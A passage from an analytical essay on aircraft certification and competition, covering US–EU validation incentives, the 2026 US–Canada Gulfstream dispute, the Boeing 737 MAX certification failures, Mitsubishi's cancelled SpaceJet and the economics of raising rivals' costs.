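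The two sides also recognise each other's delegation systems, so when EASA relies on an FAA finding, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA may have made it. Delegation systems that either side introduced after the agreement took effect must first go through confidence-building measures, and each side must tell the other about significant changes in what it delegates.

The oversight board reviews the arrangement's performance every year, using figures such as the second authority's working hours, its flight-test hours and the time it takes to issue an approval. The figures required by the procedures do not include the number of faults found by a second examination. An authority could therefore improve its figures by examining aircraft less thoroughly, and the board could not tell from them whether the authority had missed anything.

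Since 1999, ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme has examined whether countries have the laws, staff and procedures to carry out their duties under the convention, including those for airworthiness. ICAO publishes a score for each country and warns other countries when it finds a significant safety concern. It cannot withdraw a certificate or ground an airline, so the audits' effect depends on what other governments do with the results.

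The FAA can do more, because it controls access to a large market. Under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, which began in 1992, it assesses whether a foreign authority supervises its airlines to ICAO standards. If the authority fails, the country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The FAA downgraded Mexico from May 2021 until September 2023, and Mexican airlines could not add flights during that time, whatever their own safety records. This gives airlines a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

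ICAO's programme looks at the system as a whole, and the FAA's assessments cover the supervision of airlines. Neither tests whether an authority judged a particular aircraft design correctly. The main outside check on designs is still validation.

### What a second look does to competition

In the two-firm example, a firm earned 13 more by skipping assurance. Suppose that a lax home authority never notices the gap, but a foreign authority that finds it holds up sales worth 60 to the manufacturer. Skipping assurance is then profitable only if the foreign authority's chance of finding the gap is below about 22%. If EASA were the foreign authority, read a random quarter of the evidence and recognised every gap in what it read, the expected loss would be 15, more than the firm gains by skipping.

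A manufacturer can predict what EASA will review, because EASA publishes its list of safety emphasis items and shares the approved work plan with the company. The company can expect EASA to study a new battery, for example, and leave the ordinary wing analysis to the FAA. EASA may then have almost no chance of finding a gap in the wing analysis. Validation therefore protects well against a lax home authority where a design is new, but much less where it looks familiar. A few unannounced checks outside the agreed criteria would make inadequate work riskier for the company and take little extra effort, but under current procedures the home authority is expected to challenge such checks.

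The foreign authority's review also puts pressure only on manufacturers that export. A company that sells nearly all its aircraft at home loses little if a foreign authority rejects them. Boeing and Airbus sell worldwide, so a certificate accepted only at home would be worth far less to them.

Full duplication would give stronger protection, but authorities would have to do much more work. If a complete certification takes 100 units of work and four authorities each do it in full, the total is 400. If one does it in full and the other three each do a quarter of it, the total is 175. A manufacturer's costs would rise less steeply, since one test can often serve several authorities. But its engineers would still have to answer four sets of questions, which would be hardest on a small company.

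The 25% limit also applies to fees, but only once the Bilateral Oversight Board has confirmed that the second authority's involvement has fallen as planned. Until then, the limit is 95% of the fee for a full certification. This is a sensible safeguard for the authorities' budgets, but an exporter could pay almost the full price for a partial review.

### How EASA's reliance on the FAA changed after 2019

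Before 2019 the FAA and EASA were trying to review less of each other's work. In 2016 they approved a plan to reduce the second authority's involvement, and Aviation Today (2017) described a new revision of the procedures as their latest effort to cut unnecessary duplication. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. EASA did its own review of the aircraft and cleared it to fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. In early 2021 Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, told the European Parliament that the agency would review American designs more independently.

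EASA has probably changed how it uses the discretion it already had, though the written rules hardly reflect this. Under Revision 7 of the procedures, from 2023, each authority is still meant to rely on the other as far as possible. But an accident on a similar design is a recognised reason for reading test reports, so EASA could look much harder at the flight controls of a new Boeing without changing the procedures.

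The Boeing 777X, a large long-haul airliner, is the usual example of how much a manufacturer can lose when regulators stop accepting familiar methods without question. In January 2021 Boeing postponed the first delivery to late 2023 and took a charge of 6.5 billion dollars. It cited an updated assessment of certification requirements around the world. After discussions with regulators, it also planned to change the electronics that drive the flight controls. In October 2025 it postponed the first delivery again, to 2027. These figures don't show what EASA's scrutiny alone cost, because in 2021 Boeing also cited weak demand during the pandemic, and the FAA had itself become stricter.

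### The Gulfstream dispute

Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, also used to rubber-stamp aircraft that the FAA had certified, but has examined them in detail since the 737 MAX crashes, says John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, in paNOW's *Fact File* (2026). Staff retirements and transfers have also slowed the regulator. The closer scrutiny became part of a trade dispute in early 2026.

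Gulfstream, based in Georgia, and Bombardier, based in Montreal, compete for buyers of large business jets. The FAA certified Gulfstream's G500 in 2018, the G600 in 2019, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025. At the start of 2026, Transport Canada had approved none of them. According to Gradek, the regulator was concerned that ice could form in the fuel system in very cold conditions.

The FAA also knew of the problem. Castanet's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* reports that in 2024 the FAA granted a temporary exemption that gave Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that the G700 and G800 work properly when ice may form in the fuel system. This let Gulfstream sell the aircraft before completing the proof, which Transport Canada hesitated to allow. Validation is meant to bring out ordinary disagreements like this one. Under the US–EU procedures,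 which do not bind Canada, a new exemption is also a reason for the second authority to look more closely.

On 29 January 2026 President Trump wrote that Canada had wrongfully and illegally refused to certify the four jets. In the same post, quoted in International Business Times' *Trump Demands Bombardier Build Jets in America or Lose U.S. Sales*, he announced that he was withdrawing American certification from Bombardier's Global Express jets and every other Canadian-built aircraft, and threatened a 50% tariff on them. White House officials later said the decertification would apply only to new aircraft. Over 5,400 Canadian-made aircraft were already on the American register, according to Narcity's *Canada just approved US-made jets under threat of massive new tariffs*, and experts doubted that a president could decertify any of them, since the FAA normally does that.

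Transport Canada approved the two older Gulfstream models in mid-February and the G700 and G800 on 23 February, 25 days after the threat. The United States imposed neither the decertification nor the tariff (The Korea Times, *Trump says Canada's Bombardier cannot sell in US unless it builds there*, 2026).

Gradek thinks the threat ended Transport Canada's hesitation. Steven MacKinnon, the transport minister, denied that political pressure had played a part and said the applications had been at various stages. Both accounts fit the dates. The approvals came while Gulfstream still had about ten months to satisfy the FAA on icing, which makes the timing look bad, but Transport Canada may have seen enough evidence by then. Richard Leblanc, a professor of governance at York University, asked the department to disclose why it had approved the jets when it did. His request was reasonable, because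 only the technical reasons could settle whether Canada had given in to the threat.

Little published evidence supports the opposite accusation, that Canada had held up Gulfstream to protect Bombardier. Trump later said that Canada had refused certification for ten years, but the FAA had certified the oldest of the four jets less than eight years earlier and the newest about one year earlier. The FAA also considered the icing problem serious enough to set a deadline. Still, Transport Canada did not directly answer when The Canadian Press asked whether it had delayed Gulfstream to help Bombardier.

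Canada's approvals did not end the pressure on Bombardier. After trade talks collapsed in August, Trump declared on 7 September that Bombardier could no longer sell aircraft in the United States unless it built them there. He issued no executive order with the declaration. About 55% of the company's 2025 revenue of 9.6 billion dollars came from the United States, so a ban would have threatened more than 5 billion dollars a year. Trump dropped the threat on 19 October at an event in Kansas, where Bombardier has a factory (Reynolds, 2026, *Trump walks back threat to ban Bombardier sales in U.S*). BNN Bloomberg's *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026) gives American jobs as the reason, so the withdrawal, like the threat, had nothing to do with airworthiness.

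### Can recognition survive as a trade weapon?

Mutual acceptance formally survived in 2026, since no Canadian aircraft lost its American approval. Gradek said in WTOP News' *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026) that withdrawing certification for trade reasons would be unprecedented. Manufacturers and airlines plan decades ahead, assuming that an aircraft can lose its certificate only because of a safety problem.

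The US–EU agreement gives European and American companies some protection against a similar threat. A side can suspend acceptance only after a disagreement about findings or approvals, not over tariffs. Either side can end the whole agreement for any reason on 60 days' notice, but existing certificates would remain valid. Airlines with aircraft already in service are therefore fairly safe, but a manufacturer in the middle of validating a new design could lose the shorter route and face a full second certification. The agreement also does not prevent either government from imposing a tariff.

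The greater danger to assurance is that authorities keep recognising each other's certificates but become afraid to refuse one. The importing country's review restrains a lax home authority only if the importing country can refuse approval. If a refusal may bring a 50% tariff on a whole industry, a small country has reason to approve an aircraft its engineers still doubt. Manufacturers from large countries would then face weaker checks abroad than competitors from smaller countries, even under the same written standards. Authorities could make such pressure easier to detect by publishing their technical reasons whenever they approve a design they had previously held back.

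## The Boeing 737 MAX and competition under a common rule

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA and other authorities validated it. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Airbus was selling a rival aircraft under the same formal requirements, but the process allowed the authorities to examine less of Boeing's aircraft in several ways.

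Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examines the certification of the flight controls. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) covers the wider history, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason for caution about its harsher judgements, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own emails, minutes and presentations.

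### From the A320neo to the MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The following month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

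American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years. In the spring of 2011 its chief executive called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. This account comes from the New York Times, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites. On 20 July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, 130 of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 737s with new engines, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the new version, the 737 MAX, on 30 August with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

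Boeing had reversed its plan in under eight months, and the threat of losing American is the obvious explanation. Cost also mattered. An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and putting new engines on the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing was also reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787 it built, so it had reason to avoid another expensive project even without competition from the A320neo.

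Updating an old aircraft does not in itself reduce assurance, and Airbus had done the same. But the 737 was the older design, dating from 1967, while the A320 dated from the 1980s. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which could lead to a stall. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

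### Keeping older standards

The changed-product rule determines which standards apply when a manufacturer modifies a certified design. If the change is significant, the changed parts and anything they affect must normally meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer can ask to keep an older standard by arguing that the change does not affect the area concerned, or that complying with the newer standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety. FAA engineers review the supporting data and decide.

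Some such rule is necessary, because manufacturers would make fewer improvements if each one required bringing the whole aircraft up to current standards. The MAX, however, was a large change. Boeing listed 201 significant differences from the previous model, 94 of them in the aircraft's systems. In July 2012 the FAA classed the MAX as a significant change, so the newest standards applied wherever Boeing did not obtain an exception.

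Boeing wanted an exception to the newer standard for the warnings pilots receive when something fails. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first. The 737 had no such system. In June 2012, a Boeing employee warned in an internal presentation that full compliance would bring considerable cost and schedule risk and would affect pilot training. The presentation proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain, and called for help from Boeing's finance staff on "how to structure our cost story".

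The FAA granted the exception. The presentation is good evidence that Boeing wanted it for commercial reasons, but the rule allows applicants to argue about cost, and preparing such an argument is not deception. The exception's effect on the crashes is less certain. The pilots faced a confusing mass of warnings, and some experts believe a central alerting system might have helped them, but this does not show that it would have saved either aircraft.

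Airbus could have applied for the same exception but had little to gain from it, because the A320 already had a central alerting system. The changed-product rule therefore favours the manufacturer with the older design, even though the rule's wording is the same for both.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product process, and that the process worked for individual changes. But the process did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of many changes, their interaction with existing systems, or how crews would respond to them. Pilots had to deal with all 201 changes at once, but each change could look acceptable on its own, and the rule did not require an analysis of all interactions across the whole aircraft.

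### The wish to avoid simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without time in a simulator. The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots who switch between versions of an aircraft. Level A can consist of reading printed material. Boeing aimed for level B, which allows training on a computer. The chief project engineer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that this was a "design objective" of the programme.

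The MAX's light training requirements saved airlines money and probably helped Boeing compete with Airbus. An airline that replaced its 737s with A320neos would have to train its pilots on a different type, while the same pilots could learn the MAX in a few hours. A simulator requirement would have reduced that advantage.

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that required Boeing to cut the price of each MAX by at least 1 million dollars if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options by early 2017, so Boeing stood to lose between 200 million and almost 400 million dollars. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned 12 to 15 million dollars on each MAX, so a million-dollar cut was about 7 to 8% of that. Boeing could have absorbed the loss, but it would have come on top of weaker sales elsewhere. In 2015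 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned that some customers could not recover from a simulator requirement, because there were too few simulators.

The training objective also influenced the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured value. The 787 already had one. Management rejected the proposal for the MAX because of the cost and because the indicator might have led to simulator training.

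In July 2014, Boeing announced that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the matter. The FAA provisionally approved level B training in August 2016 and estimated that it would take about two hours. Even then, Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed foreign airlines that wanted simulator sessions for their crews, and he talked at least one out of it.

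### What the FAA knew about MCAS

In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a condition within four seconds, and the expected response affects how much assurance the system needs. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing gave the result to the FAA, airlines or MAX pilots. Boeing replied that it had no obligation to share the documents with the FAA.

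In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the 737's existing speed-trim system. They did so because, according to the minutes, "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function. The minutes are the clearest written link between Boeing's wish to save money and how it described MCAS to regulators.

On 30 March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. One of the two managers, the chief project engineer, later said he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

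The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted, as Reuters reported. Boeing also failed to brief regulators adequately about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The Department of Transportation's inspector general later concluded that the FAA did not have a complete picture of MCAS until after the crash in Indonesia. Before that crash, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the plane's nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it.

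### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Some Boeing employees make findings for the FAA. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA does not have to hire thousands of engineers to repeat their work, but these employees depend on Boeing for their pay and promotions.

Some of these employees asked the right questions about MCAS. In 2015, one raised the possibility that a single sensor failure could affect it. After a test flight in June 2016, another raised concerns about faulty sensor data and whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. The delegation system had enough expertise to find the problem, but colleagues, especially Boeing's test pilots, discounted the second employee's concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

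At least four of the delegated employees also knew about the ten-second test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another delegated employee agreed to postpone the repair of a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, and planned to fix it in 2020. By the time of the first crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault, and it told the FAA and its customers only after the crash. The alert was part of the approved design, so these aircraft did not conform to their type certificate. In other cases the employees' silence broke no FAA rule.

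AIN (2019) reported that the joint panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered delegated staff across the company, so it cannot show that pressure changed any particular finding on the MAX.

The panel found that the FAA had too few specialists on the MAX to make up for this, and that they knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). Taking work back from Boeing would have helped only if the FAA had supported its own engineers. In at least one case, over lightning protection on the 787, FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents doubted that anyone would address safety concerns, and 43% thought the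 agency delegated too much.

### Pressure and motive

The records leave little doubt that people working on the MAX were under pressure to save time and money. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to lower costs. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and after the first flight the company gave the chief project engineer stock as a reward for keeping to the schedule.

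It is harder to establish what individual managers believed. The emails do not show that senior managers knew MCAS was likely to cause a crash and sold the aircraft anyway. In June 2016 one engineer asked whether it was a safety problem that MCAS could activate repeatedly. A colleague answered that he did not think so, but then described a pilot fighting the system until the aircraft was badly out of trim. This looks more like poor judgement than indifference to a known danger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also considers it unclear whether Boeing coordinated the redesign of MCAS with the request to remove it from the manual, though both happened on the same day.

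The evidence of deception is stronger for the training decision. In a settlement with the Department of Justice in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. The admission establishes the company's responsibility, but a jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

The committee also cites the economist William Lazonick, who notes that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019 and suggests that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. Boeing could therefore have afforded more assurance, but it might not have spent the money that way even if it had bought back fewer shares.

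By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at about $19 billion. If the only costs at stake had been that loss and a $400 million rebate to Southwest, avoiding simulator training would have been worthwhile financially only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 2 percentage points. Hunt's study cited the enormous cost of failure as one reason aviation firms do not undercut each other on safety. But that cost deters managers only from risks they recognise, and a company that discounts its engineers' doubts will underestimate its risks.

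### The return to service and the 2020 Act

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. In January 2020, Boeing also recommended simulator training, which it had spent years trying to avoid. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

The European and Canadian authorities did their own reviews rather than simply accept that decision. EASA insisted on approving the design changes itself and reviewed parts of the flight controls beyond MCAS. EASA and Transport Canada each ran their own test flights. When they cleared the aircraft, both allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, a procedure the FAA had not adopted. EASA also got Boeing to agree to develop a further source of angle-of-attack data. The reviews led to improvements, but EASA had also approved the original MAX.

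Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. The agency must also check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. The Act left the changed-product rule in place but required the FAA to review it with other authorities.

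These measures address the main failures in the MAX case, though they have not made Boeing's delegated staff fully independent. An expert panel created under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these staff, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

### The exception for the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The Act also barred the FAA, after 27 December 2022, from certifying any airliner without a modern crew alerting system. The deadline affected two versions of the MAX that the FAA had not yet certified, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. Boeing's chief executive suggested that the company might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not help.

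Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same cockpit, since many would fly more than one version. The argument has some merit, because a pilot who switches between two warning systems may misread one. But it would apply equally to every later version of the 737, so accepting it each time would keep the old system in production indefinitely. Relatives of the crash victims opposed an extension.

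Congress lifted the deadline for both models in late December 2022, on the condition that Boeing add an improved angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, first on the MAX 10 and then on the rest of the MAX fleet. The exception led to some improvements on aircraft already in service, which the original deadline would not have affected.

The companies did not get every concession they sought. Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 temporarily from standards affecting its engine anti-icing system, which could overheat and damage the engine's housing. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, weeks after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Redesigning the system then helped delay both the MAX 7 and the MAX 10.

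The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after Boeing had made nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Boeing expects to deliver the first aircraft in 2027 and has 1,555 on order, over 30% of its MAX backlog, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The years of delay held up a large part of Boeing's business. The MAX 7 needs separate approval.

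Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the certificate also starts the deadlines for the improvements to other MAX aircraft. Under the 2022 law, newly built aircraft must have them within one year and existing aircraft within three. CAPA – Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act. That is true only of the Act as Congress amended it, since the original would have required the modern alerting system.

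### Did the rule fail, or the exceptions to it?

The argument that the common rule itself failed rests largely on how much of the MAX complied with it. In February 2019, between the two crashes, an FAA office's draft review of MCAS found no breach of the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concludes that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed. That system also includes the changed-product rule and delegation, both of which other manufacturers can use.

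Boeing kept an old alerting system that a new aircraft could not have had, so others could blame the exceptions that permitted it. But MCAS was a new function, and no exception allowed Boeing to do a poor analysis of how MCAS could fail. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not necessarily have made it safer.

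The 787 supports that conclusion. It was a new design, yet authorities grounded it in 2013 after two battery incidents. American accident investigators found that FAA oversight was inadequate, that Boeing had made mistaken safety assumptions, and that both the FAA and Boeing's delegated staff had missed serious faults. These failures were much the same as those in the MAX case, but an old design could not explain them.

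The main failure was therefore in how the aircraft was checked. With stricter limits on exceptions, the MAX's pilots would have had better warnings, but the FAA would still not have known the result of the ten-second test. Airbus could not have raised the problem either, because it had no way to know about a test result in Boeing's internal files. The duty to disclose safety-critical information addresses this more directly than the deadline on crew alerting did, although it still depends on the manufacturer to recognise which results are critical.

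## Mitsubishi's SpaceJet and the burden on a new entrant

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a Japanese engineering group, had very little experience with certification when it launched a regional jet in March 2008, whereas Boeing and Airbus had decades of it when they competed over the MAX and the A320neo. Mitsubishi worked on the aircraft for almost 15 years, first as the Mitsubishi Regional Jet and from 2019 as the SpaceJet, and never obtained a type certificate. Its rivals faced much the same standards, but Mitsubishi had to learn how to meet them and was likely to sell fewer aircraft to pay for the work.

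### Six changes of plan

The project grew out of a government-funded study of a jet with 30 to 50 seats. In 2005 Mitsubishi moved to 70 to 90 seats because the market for the smaller size looked too limited. It applied for a Japanese type certificate in October 2007. Japan had not produced an airliner since the YS-11, a propeller aircraft of the 1960s.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *完成機事業への取組みと課題* (2023), a presentation to Japan's economy ministry, lists the original schedule and six revisions.

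| Date of plan | First delivery expected | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Second half of 2013 | Original plan |
| September 2009 | Early 2014 | Metal wing instead of a composite one, rounder fuselage |
| April 2012, then August 2013 | Late 2015 or early 2016, then the second quarter of 2017 | No agreed certification plan, which halted production; late equipment, software and test plans |
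| December 2015 | Mid-2018 | Review of the whole schedule after the first flight |
| January 2017 | Mid-2020 | New equipment layout and wiring to meet the latest safety standards |
| February 2020 | Under review | Growing number of modifications, which delayed the test aircraft |

At launch, Mitsubishi expected to deliver the first aircraft in about five and a half years. Almost nine years after launch, it expected to need another three and a half years.

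The aircraft first flew in November 2015, and Mitsubishi opened a flight-test centre at Moses Lake in the United States the following year. Official certification flights began in March 2019. Mitsubishi paused development in October 2020, kept a smaller team on the certification documents, and cancelled the project on 7 February 2023. By then the test aircraft had flown more than 3,900 hours without a safety problem, according to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' results presentation from that day, *2022年度第3四半期決算説明資料* (2023).

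*Japan's SpaceJet dream to compete with Boeing, Airbus was a flight of fancy* (Ryall) puts the project's cost at 7.6 billion dollars, without separating certification from design and production. Mitsubishi considered the certification work about 70% complete and expected the rest to take several years at about 100 billion yen a year, or roughly 770 million dollars at the exchange rate in the company's forecasts. The whole group, which also makes gas turbines and warships, planned to spend 130 billion yen on research and development that year.

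### Learning to produce the evidence

The economy ministry, METI, reviewed the failure twice. Its aircraft industry strategy, *航空機産業戦略* (2024), gives four causes that reinforced each other: poor understanding of certification, inexperience with foreign suppliers, the market, and the form of government support. The strategy is less critical of the aircraft, since 3,900 hours of test flights suggest that the engineering had reached a reasonable standard.

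Mitsubishi's main experience with certifying a jet of its own came from the MU-300, a business jet from around 1980. By 2008 airliners relied so heavily on electronics and software that tests could not cover every case, so a manufacturer also had to show that it had followed a disciplined process throughout development, as DO-178C requires for software. Such evidence is hard to produce afterwards because it records how engineers worked. A company that learns of the requirement late may have to redo the work.

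Mitsubishi also admits to management mistakes. It changed the design after production had started because its checks between stages were too weak, and it put the next milestone, such as the first flight, ahead of the programme as a whole. It also recruited foreign experts with recent certification experience too late. According to Forecast International's *MHI Discontinues SpaceJet Regional Aircraft Program*, the company's two main lessons were that it hadn't understood certification well enough at the start and that it lacked the resources for such a long development.

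The suppliers made this worse. About 80% of the aircraft's equipment came from abroad, and Mitsubishi chose products with a good record to reduce risk. But it still had to show that equipment that had worked well in other aircraft was safe in this one, and the extra compliance work added weight. Suppliers also needed new specifications after each redesign, and Mitsubishi often sent them late. Costs stayed high and parts arrived behind schedule.

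### An authority that was also learning

Before the SpaceJet, Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, had not fully reviewed a Japanese airliner for about half a century. MLIT's *型式証明への取組み* (2023) describes how the ministry prepared. MLIT opened a review centre near the project in 2004, three years before Mitsubishi applied, and had 73 staff there by fiscal 2011. It recruited from manufacturers, airlines, research institutes and the armed forces. It also brought FAA specialists to Japan in 2005 and 2006 to discuss subjects such as structures and flight performance, and later reviewed the aircraft alongside them.

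MLIT maintains that it had kept its knowledge current by certifying Japanese propeller aircraft and helicopters and by approving foreign airliners. This experience was useful, but approving a Boeing that the FAA has already certified is easier than deciding for the first time what evidence a new airliner needs. The production halt is the best sign that both the company and the authority had problems, because they must agree on a certification plan. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries also recalls that regulators and established manufacturers were still working out how to show compliance for such software-dependent aircraft.

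METI does not list the authority's inexperience among its four causes. METI might have been reluctant to blame another ministry, and Mitsubishi had little to gain from criticising the authority that certifies its products. A more experienced authority would probably have noticed gaps in the plan earlier, but these accounts don't show how many of the lost years that would have saved. The company's own mistakes explain much of the delay by themselves.

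### The pandemic and the American market

The pandemic explains very little of the delay. Mitsubishi had already revised the schedule five times by January 2017, and it attributed the sixth revision, in February 2020, to the growing number of modifications. On the original schedule, it would have been selling aircraft for about six years before the pandemic. The pandemic did make it harder to continue, because suppliers were short of staff as air travel recovered, and the strongest of them gave priority to foreign manufacturers' programmes.

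The market was a more serious obstacle. Large American airlines pay regional airlines to fly some of their routes, but "scope clauses" in the large airlines' contracts with their own pilots limit the size of the aircraft the regional airlines may use. Mitsubishi expected the pilots' unions to relax these limits and developed the 90-seat M90 first. A shortage of pilots then strengthened the unions, and the limits stayed. Even with a type certificate, the M90 would not have suited its main market. Mitsubishi studied a smaller version, the M100, but expected it to need several more years of work after the M90 was certified.

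At its peak the project had more than 400 orders, and Mitsubishi estimated the whole regional jet market at about 3,000 aircraft. The Diplomat's *Mitsubishi Scraps Development of Japan's Homegrown Jet* (2023) reported that Izumisawa Seiji, the group's president, called the decision to stop "very regrettable". Certification problems caused most of the delay, but Mitsubishi would not pay to finish the aircraft because the market was poor. An established manufacturer might have certified the M90 on time and still lost money on it.

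METI also considered whether Japan could have certified the aircraft for domestic use only, without American or European approval. It rejected the idea on commercial grounds, since Japanese airlines had ordered at most 57 of them. China, which has a larger home market and a state-backed manufacturer, has certified its C919 this way.

### The same cost over fewer aircraft

Suppose that certifying an airliner costs its manufacturer 1.5 billion dollars, whatever the number it later sells. The figure is only illustrative.

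| Aircraft sold | Certification cost per aircraft |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | $0.5 million |
| 400 | $3.75 million |
| 300 | $5 million |
| 57 | $26 million |

Complying with the same rule costs ten times as much per aircraft for a producer that sells 300 as for one that sells 3,000. Moody's estimated the profit on each 737 MAX at $12 million to $15 million. At that profit, a cost of $0.5 million per aircraft would take about 4% from the larger producer, while a cost of $5 million would take between a third and two-fifths from the smaller one. A regional jet sells for less, so the smaller producer would probably lose an even larger share.

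The real difference may exceed tenfold because the fixed cost is rarely the same for both. METI notes that experience from one aircraft stays with a company's people and makes the next one easier. If the newcomer spends $3 billion because it makes mistakes an experienced rival would avoid, its cost per aircraft is $10 million, or 20 times the rival's. Delay also adds interest. If a company borrows $1.5 billion at 8% and cannot start to repay it for seven years, the debt grows to almost $2.6 billion.

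Every other fixed cost, such as design or a new factory, has the same effect as certification. Spread over 400 aircraft, the SpaceJet's reported cost of 7.6 billion dollars comes to 19 million each. If certification cost 1.5 billion, it would account for about a fifth of the total. A new manufacturer would struggle against Boeing even without a certification requirement.

### Do incumbents gain from heavy rules?

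*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that a dominant firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs. A firm that tries to drive out rivals with low prices loses money first and may never recover it. If it raises their costs instead, they produce less, and the firm can increase its price or market share at once, even if no rival leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

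In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, its equations imply that the price rises by

*c* / (1 + *d* / ((1 − *m*) × *s*)),

where *c* is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, *m* is the dominant firm's market share, and *d* and *s* measure how strongly buyers and the small firms respond to price. Suppose a rule adds 10 to the small firms' unit cost, the dominant firm has 80% of the market, *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 2. The price then rises by about 4.4. If the rule adds only 1 to the dominant firm's own average cost, it earns 3.4 more on every unit.

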